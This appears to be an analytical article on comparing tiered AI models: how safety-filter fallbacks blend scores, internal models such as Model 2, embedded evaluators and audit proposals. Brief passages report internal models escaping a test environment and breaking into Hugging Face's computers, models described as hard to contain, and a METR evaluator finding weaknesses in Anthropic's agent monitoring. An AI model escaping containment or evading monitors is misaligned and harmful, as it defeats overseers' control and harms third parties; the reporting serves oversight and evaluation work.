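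A chemistry question sent to Fable 5 may get an answer from Fable 5, an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, or a refusal. If the filters let the question through, Fable 5 answers. If they block it in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. If they block it in the API, which most testers use, Opus 4.8 answers only if the tester has switched on fallback. Otherwise the tester gets a refusal with a reason.

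The filters often trigger partway through long tasks. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis and found that, on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the score reflects the work of both models.

Testers can easily overlook this. Some testing software, including UK AISI's own program, records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

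The filter for AI development originally changed the model's abilities while the model was running, instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had replaced it by 11 June, but anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI development tasks in the first two days may have measured a deliberately altered model.

### How often testers got the weaker model

Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Benchmarks contain more science and security questions than ordinary work does, so most testers saw higher rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index but only 2% on its test of professional work.

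| Test of Fable 5 | Tester | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Artificial Analysis | 2% of tasks |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | Artificial Analysis | 9% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Anthropic | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | The benchmark's evaluators | About 35% of tasks |
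| ExploitBench (building exploits) | Anthropic | 99% of attempts |

An average over sessions also doesn't show which users trigger the filters. A lawyer might use Fable 5 for months without getting a response from Opus 4.8, while a security researcher might get one every day.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The 8% figure for Fable 5 is a share of tasks rather than tokens, so the lower number for Fable 5.1 doesn't show that the filters had become less strict.

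### The arithmetic of a blended score

If the fallback model answers a share $f$ of the questions, the overall score is

$$S = (1 - f)\,a + f\,b$$

Here $a$ is Fable 5's success rate on the questions it answers itself, and $b$ is the fallback model's success rate on the questions it receives. A tester who counts every blocked question as a failure sets $b$ to zero and gets $(1-f)\,a$.

The testing company Vals AI published both kinds of score. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

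Subtracting one score from the other gives $f\,b$, which is 37.62 percentage points. Since $b$ can't exceed 100%, Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It earned 55.56% on its own, so it must have answered at least that share and can't have refused more than 44.4%. It therefore refused roughly 75 to 88 questions.

The same figures show that Fable 5 got at least 89% of the questions it answered right. The lower score therefore fairly describes what a customer without fallback would get, but it is almost useless as a measure of the model's knowledge of science. The higher score is a poor measure too, because Opus 4.8 supplied well over a third of the answers. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, less than a point above the score with fallback. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, so replacing one strong model with another barely changes the result.

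On Vals AI's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. The difference is small because few of the tasks in that index set off the filters.

A third method is to leave out the blocked tasks. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable 5 won narrowly, by 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those counted as zero for Fable 5, its average would drop to

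$$\frac{917 \times 92.9}{943} \approx 90.3$$

and it would lose to Opus 4.8, assuming that Opus 4.8 did about as well on the 26 as on the rest. In a contest this close, refusals on fewer than 3% of the tasks are enough to reverse the ranking.

With Fable 5.1, which came out in September, the three methods gave very different results on one test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. (The initials usually stand for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live software services running.) The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% with those tasks counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successes, which allows the rest to be worked out:

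| How the tester treats the 195 assisted tasks | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the fallback model's work | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Counts them as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Leaves them out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

A company claiming parity with Fable 5.1 could choose any of these figures as its target. The last figure may overstate the model's ability, because the 67 tasks that got past the filters could well have been easier than the others.

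### A mismatch in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) presents a benchmark of more than 1,000 long tasks, which its creators developed with over 250 industry experts. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. Rearranging the formula gives the share of diverted tasks:

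$$f = \frac{a - S}{a - b} = \frac{22.8 - 22.0}{22.8 - 17.6} \approx 15\%$$

But the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. At that rate, the combined score should have been 21.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it only allows $f$ to be between about 13% and 17%.

The mismatch is unexplained. The evaluators may have left some refused tasks out of the combined score, and the numbers would fit if they had dropped about two thirds of them. Or the 35% may be a share of something other than the tasks used for the three scores, such as separate attempts.

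The uncertainty about $f$ doesn't affect the ranking much. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% overall, so it was slightly ahead either way. These scores also suggest that the diverted tasks were no harder than the rest, at least for GPT-5.5, so the lower pass rate on those tasks probably reflects the change of model.

### Why blocked tasks are not a random sample

The published averages for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 give a good estimate of Fable 5's score only if the blocked tasks resemble the others. The blocked tasks may differ, because the filters choose them by subject.

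Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how far off such an estimate can be. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The filters triggered fallback in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, so the formula predicts 86.9% for Fable 5, but it scored 84.3%. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on attempts without fallback, it must have scored almost 18 points lower than Mythos 5 would have on the rest, even though Opus 4.8 scored only about five points lower than Mythos 5 overall.

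One likely reason is that the filters catch security-related tasks, where the newer model's lead is biggest. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the flags and Opus 4.8 captured 40%. Opus 4.8 may also do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts from the beginning. But each score comes from only 445 attempts, with a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so chance could explain much of the 2.6-point shortfall.

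### What one tier's score says about the other

As with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a government needs to know what the model can do without its filters, while a customer needs a test with the filters on and the fallback setting it will use.

Fable 5's score still limits what Mythos 5's score could be. Without filters, Mythos 5 should keep the successes that Fable 5 achieved on its own, and at best it would also succeed on every blocked task. Apart from random variation, its score must therefore lie between $(1-f)\,a$ and $(1-f)\,a + f$, a range as wide as the share of blocked tasks.

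How useful this is depends on the test. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures gives a score of 79.03%, and counting them as successes gives 87.6%, so the unfiltered model would score somewhere in that range. On SRE Bench, the same reasoning gives a range of 10.7% to 85.1%, which is too wide to be useful.

Mythos 5's score is a good guide to Fable 5's where the filters rarely act. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic measured 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5. It reports no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, because the filters fire so consistently that its performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 beat GPT-5.5's best score by 4.6 points and Fable 5 beat it by 0.9. A claim that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's new model at command-line work would therefore have been reasonable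 for Fable 5, the public tier, but doubtful for Mythos 5, the restricted one.

The filters don't explain every gap between the tiers' published scores, however. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Anthropic measured 59.0% for Mythos 5, while Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Even if Opus 4.8 had failed all of those questions, and they were of average difficulty for Mythos 5, the filters would have lowered the score only to 53.7%. Differences between the two testers probably explain more of the gap. Opus 4.8 also scored higher at Anthropic (49.8%) than at Artificial Analysis (less than 46%).

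### Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic told Glasswing partners that Mythos 5 would be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases", at less than half the price. The system card supports the performance claim. Its main table has scores for both models in 17 rows. Mythos 5 is ahead in 15, but the two models are less than three points apart in 12 of the 17.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
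|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| ArxivMath (research mathematics) | 78.5% | 68.7% |
| RiemannBench (research mathematics) | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard tasks | 46.1% | 29.6% |

The largest gains are on hard tests where both models have room to improve. "Somewhat stronger" may therefore understate the difference in research mathematics and biology, though RiemannBench has only 25 problems. In cybersecurity, the lead on ExploitBench was nine points (78% to 69%).

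One company had full access to both models, so the comparison avoids some of the problems of using a rival's scores, but outsiders couldn't repeat it. *Behold Mythos!* notes that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available when the model came out.

### Private questions and the June withdrawal

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, to help detect attacks spread over many requests. It said it would not train models on this data and would log every time an employee looked at it. But some testers were unwilling to hand over private questions on those terms, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

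ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain its semi-private puzzles. The decision was reasonable even if Anthropic kept its promise, because any stored copy can leak, and a leak would spoil the puzzles for testing later models. Retention rules mainly affect held-out benchmarks, since the questions in public ones are already available.

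The obstacle was temporary. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on its first set of puzzles and 89.2% on its second, so the two organisations presumably reached an agreement.

In June, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. During the suspension, testers could not finish their tests, rerun doubtful results or try a different fallback setting. Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards, so the June scores no longer described the product on sale.

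Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested both releases. On APEX-SWE, its software engineering test, the score for connecting systems fell from 61.33% to 59.33%, while the score for "observability" (finding faults from a running program's records) fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. If the two halves count equally, the overall score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. On a separate test of agents doing professional work, the two releases scored about the same.

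Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards, but also suggests that the new release struggles with diagnosis. The first explanation is more convincing because finding faults in live systems resembles the work in SRE Bench, where the filters later diverted three quarters of Fable 5.1's tasks. Investigating a crashed server can look a lot like attacking one. Fable 5 still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE.

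A Fable score can also change because of the fallback model. Anthropic's apps pass blocked requests to the most recent Opus model, so each new Opus can raise $b$ without any change to Fable. Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, while Fable 5 had used only Opus 4.8, so part of any difference between the two Fable models' blended scores could come from Opus 5.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

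Anthropic kept the two names for its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. ARC Prize's listing for Fable 5.2, dated 9 November, shows 93.8% on its second set of puzzles and 97.7% on its third, a set of interactive games. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, listed eight days later, scored 95.8% and 100%. OpenAI's public model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's on both tests.

ARC Prize's results since June include no Mythos model, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 was ahead of Mythos 5.2. Abstract puzzles seem unlikely to set off filters for security or biology, so the two Anthropic tiers would probably score about the same on them. The comparison is much less certain in the subjects for which Anthropic restricts Mythos.

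### When the tiers differ in cost

OpenAI's tiers are simpler. Astra is the expensive version of its GPT-6 models, Sol is a cheaper one, and the public can use both. In November, Artificial Analysis announced that the new GPT-6.2 models ranked second on its index and offered most of the best combinations of score and cost. It found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

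Outsiders can check this claim fully, since they can buy both models and run them on the same tasks. For the price of one task with GPT-6 Astra, a customer could run six with GPT-6.2 Sol. But the match is between a new, cheap model and an older, expensive one, so it doesn't mean Sol equals the current Astra.

Cost per task depends partly on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives Fable 5.1 an index score of 53 at maximum effort and Opus 5 a 51. At low effort, a task costs $2.37 with Fable 5.1 and $1.10 with Opus 5, so a buyer might reasonably prefer Opus 5 despite its lower score.

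### How effort settings change a ranking

Changing the effort setting can reverse the order of two closely matched models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the second set of puzzles at maximum effort and 88.3% at high effort. Fable 5 is listed at 89.2%, so Opus 5 ranks above it at maximum effort and below it at high effort. Both gaps are small, and ARC Prize runs each test only once, so neither ranking is well established.

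A higher effort setting doesn't always improve results. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, at high effort, not maximum effort. On the proofs of the 2026 American mathematics olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 99.8% at medium effort and the same at two higher settings.

A claim of superiority is stronger if it holds at several effort settings. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured 72.9% for Fable 5 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 on its own benchmark, with each model at its highest published effort. Fable 5 also led at every setting from medium upward, though apparently not below that. On FrontierCode, a test of production-quality programming, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort. If that is right, the choice of effort setting doesn't explain Fable 5's lead on that test.

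Settings other than effort can matter even more. On ARC Prize's interactive games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then got 38.3% with Sol by using its latest API and two other settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings if they were not developed for the test and were available to all API users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

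ARC Prize now allows two set-ups on these games. One gives every model the same minimal interface, and the other uses features designed by the model's developer, such as carrying the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize labels the results and reports them separately, so a reader can see whether a lead depends on the developer's features.

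## Models kept inside the company, and what evaluators on site can establish

Project Glasswing's members could use Mythos 5, but in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks the company's models might pose, calls it Model 2. Anthropic could compare the two models as thoroughly as it liked, but readers could not repeat the comparison.

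### What Anthropic disclosed about Model 2

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though without a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic found Model 2 better in some areas and worse in others. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data.

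Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 looks much larger on one measure than on another. On AECI, a capability index, Model 2 leads by only 1.5 points, which thezvi takes to be about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) calls this test CoBench and describes the result as "a solid win".

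Mythos Preview's score of 54.8% makes that lead look less solid. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's other tests, so either CoBench scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to ability, or the test rewards something that Mythos 5 does worse than its predecessor. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 points and Mythos Preview by only eight, but Gizchina reported only the larger gap.

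The small lead on the index may also be misleading. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't train Model 2 in a wide range of skills because it meant the model for internal work. Another possible reason is that the tests are saturated. Axios reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If the index depends on tests like these, it would understate the gap.

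All these comparisons are with Anthropic's own models, so they don't show where Model 2 stood relative to OpenAI's or Google's. Anthropic also withheld some of the evidence. According to the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, Anthropic published a redacted report and gave METR a private version. Some comparisons may never have been made, since Gizchina reports that Model 2 hadn't been through all of Anthropic's usual pre-release tests. The information was also a month old, because the report covers events only up to 15 July.

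Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of "many different exploratory versions of models" that it trains but doesn't intend to release. Gizchina, by contrast, presented Model 2 as Anthropic's next flagship. A company is usually the better source on its own plans, though it can change them.

A developer gains by making a model sound strong in a launch announcement, but in a risk report it is trying to show that its models aren't too dangerous, so it gains by making them sound manageable. Anthropic's statement that Model 2 beat Mythos 5 is therefore fairly credible, while its assurance that the improvement was modest deserves more suspicion.

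### Insiders, admissions and forecasts

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely.

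This testimony is better evidence of employees' worry than of a model's capabilities. Employees know at first hand whether they are worried, and calling a product too dangerous to release is a risky way to promote it. Those who talk to reporters may be more alarmed than their colleagues, but it would be surprising if the worry had no basis. "Far more powerful" is harder to interpret because it gives no measure. It could mean a higher score on familiar tests or a few striking successes at tasks that no public model can do.

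The baseline is also unclear, because if an employee compares an unfiltered internal model with Fable, some of the difference may come from what Fable's filters block. The report also gives no basis for ranking the two companies, since it describes both as having much stronger models in reserve.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, made two comparisons on 10 November that deserve very different weight. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that he said xAI's Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

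The first statement is an admission against interest. How much any statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{said})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{said})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{said} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{said} \mid \text{false})}$$

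Suppose a chief executive says the company's model is worse than a rival's in 30% of cases where it is worse, and in 3% of cases where it isn't. A listener who started at even odds should be about 91% confident that the model is worse after hearing this admission. Now suppose executives predict a win for their next model in 80% of cases where it will win, and in 60% of cases where it won't. Hearing that prediction should raise the same listener's confidence in a win only from 50% to 57%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values, because executives predict success whether or not their model will succeed.

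Musk's admission still has limits, because he named no tasks and didn't say how large the gap was. He may also have lost little by making it, since outsiders would find the weakness as soon as they could use Grok 4.8. Admitting a weakness in the current model can also make a boast about the next one sound more honest, as Zhou Hongyi's admission of a "20%-30% gap" did for Tulongfeng.

Unlike a vague claim of parity, the forecast has a deadline. If people agree on a test, they can check it between 10 January and 10 February 2027. But its target is fixed, so even if Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 on time, Anthropic may have a better model by then.

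### What evaluators on site can see

If a model stays inside the company, independent evaluators could go there to examine it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually while they work in the developer's offices. They may inspect monitoring systems, training environments and internal models, interview staff, and read test results, logs and incident reports. Evaluators with ordinary outside access instead send questions to whichever checkpoint the developer supplies.

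The developer still largely controls the terms of an evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that outside evaluation usually happens only when a company opts in or pays for it. Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree the terms beforehand. Under their proposal, evaluators would get anything they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. The developer could remove sensitive information from the findings, but not results that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

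METR has worked under several arrangements in 2026, some of which fell well short of this:

| Date | Company | What the evaluators had | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR evaluator, embedded for three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, on site for six days | No chance to query the model involved, and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |
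| October | Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto publication |
| November | Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

The March assessment was the first by an evaluator embedded at a leading AI developer. The METR evaluator tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. This shows that one outsider can learn something useful in three weeks. But the evaluator was testing Anthropic's oversight of its models, not their capabilities, so the result doesn't show whether one model matches another.

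The evaluators visited OpenAI to investigate an incident in which its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had six days and more logs than they could read, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues. On-site access is of limited use when evaluators have too little time to read the logs themselves.

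METR's two autumn reviews rest on very different evidence, although they have similar titles and each covers a section of the same Anthropic report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They saw only Anthropic's account, so they could judge whether its argument was sound but not whether the facts behind it were right. Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

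For the November review, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". With access to private data, METR took the possibility of a significant advance more seriously than Anthropic had. That fits the suspicion that a developer's risk report is more likely to understate progress than to exaggerate it, though METR didn't conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

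Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research in the August report, and thezvi found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. Such a threshold serves the same purpose as an equivalence margin and has the same weakness if the company can adjust it after results start coming in.

The November redaction terms were better than October's. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know which conclusions to treat with care even though they can't see the missing evidence.

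Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private material METR used, including Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and details of a staff survey. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. Publishing both versions is good practice because readers can see what changed.

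None of these engagements was designed to check a claim that one company's model equals another's. Embedded evaluators could confirm much of such a claim if asked. They could identify the checkpoint behind a score, look for runs the company left out, and check whether the harness favored the company's own model. They might also find mistakes the developer missed. According to thezvi, models in one set of Anthropic's tests had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. On some benchmarks, a model with internet access could look up the answers, so an honest company could publish an inflated score.

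An evaluator would need similar access at the rival company to check its model. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be closer than anyone else to being able to make the comparison. But Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting what evaluators take off site and imposing cooling-off periods. These precautions are sensible for a safety review, though they would make it harder to carry results from one company to the other.

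Such access may become more common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar promise. But Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun, and argue that evaluation on the companies' terms will mainly serve the companies' purposes. That objection is strong here, because a developer has little reason to invite outsiders to test its own claim.

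### What released data can show

Outsiders can sometimes learn about internal progress without going inside. On 22 November OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, which in this case was OpenAI's own code. If the model assigns a probability $p_i$ to the correct token at each of $N$ positions, the loss is

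$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower loss is better. At a loss of 0.5, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 61%, and at 0.4, about 67%.

From these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, which relate the loss to the data and computation used in training, would normally suggest a slowdown. If OpenAI's record is accurate, this is good evidence that something important had changed in its pretraining.

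The test doesn't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Its text is OpenAI's code, and there are no published figures for Anthropic's models on that code. Even if there were, OpenAI's models might have an advantage from training on similar code.

Loss per token can also mislead when models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the sum of $-\ln p_i$ over the whole file is 500 for both. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.50 and 0.40, and the second looks 20% better only because it uses more tokens. A tester can correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but only with access to the file or to enough detail about it.

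Pretraining is also only the first stage. Companies then train a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, and two models with the same pretraining loss can have different abilities afterwards. OpenAI's record is therefore most useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another. METR had to rely on the figures OpenAI chose to release even for that comparison.

### Proposals for checking claims

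Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. They consider the first level the best of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public material and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

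These grades would stop readers from mistaking a light review for a deep one, which is easy to do with METR's October and November reviews. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Such a rule would have helped with AISI's April finding on GPT-5.5, which people were still repeating after partners had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

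Grading at the levels feasible today wouldn't reliably catch selective publication. If a company runs a comparison five times and shows only one result, an auditor who relies on the company's records may never learn of the other four. The proposed audits also concern claims about safety and security, so auditors would examine "on par with Mythos" only if the company used it in an argument about risk.

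Independent verification organisations would be licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues argue that each finding should apply only to a stated version with specified components, permitted uses and operating conditions, not to a developer or product brand as a whole. That would expose the substitution of one version for another. A finding about the experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick wouldn't have covered the model people downloaded, and a finding about Mythos 5 wouldn't cover Fable 5.

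An organisation like this can't verify a model that nobody submits. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. These measures would reduce dependence on developers' goodwill, but the Illinois law and the federal bill are about catastrophic risks, so a company could pass every required audit and still exaggerate how its model compares with a rival's.

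Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose a cryptographic check on one narrower failure. In many benchmarks an AI model marks the answers, and it may be kinder to a famous developer. Under their protocol the judge marks an answer without knowing which model wrote it, then publishes

$$h = H(s, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the score, $\sigma$ is a secret random string and $H$ is a hash function. Anyone can compute a hash from its inputs, but nobody can feasibly work backwards or find a different score that gives the same hash. The random string matters because otherwise an observer could hash every possible score and see which one matched. After the judge has published $h$, the protocol reveals who wrote the answer. The judge then publishes $s$ and $\sigma$, and a program on a blockchain checks that they produce $h$.

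The judge therefore can't change its verdict after seeing the name. But the evidence that names bias AI judges is rather weak. Pardasani and Singh had seven models mark answers from three models to 58 questions, with and without the author's name. They compared 36 pairings of judge and author across two broad categories, factual and subjective questions. Three differences were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. They found larger effects on some politically sensitive topics, but they did so after dividing a small set of questions into smaller groups.

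A company could use the same method to commit to its model's answers. It would publish a hash of the complete set before the benchmark's owner released the scoring key, so it couldn't change any answers after seeing the key. Two companies with restricted models could both do this on the same fresh questions without giving anyone else access to either model. Both would see the questions, though, so the benchmark's owner would need new ones next time.

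The hash wouldn't prove which model wrote the answers, or that no person had helped. Pardasani and Singh mention another technique, zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's parameters. That would guard against the developer substituting a different model, but not against training on the test questions or choosing a favourable benchmark.

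A cryptographic commitment also doesn't prevent a company from practising in private if it already has the questions and can mark the answers itself. If a model's true score is 70% and each run has a standard error of two points, the best of ten independent runs will average about 73%. The company could commit to that run alone, and it would pass the cryptographic check because nobody had altered it. Preventing this would require the company to register the number of runs before starting and let somebody watch its computers for unregistered ones, which again requires evaluators on site. A company that expects to lose can also decline to take part.
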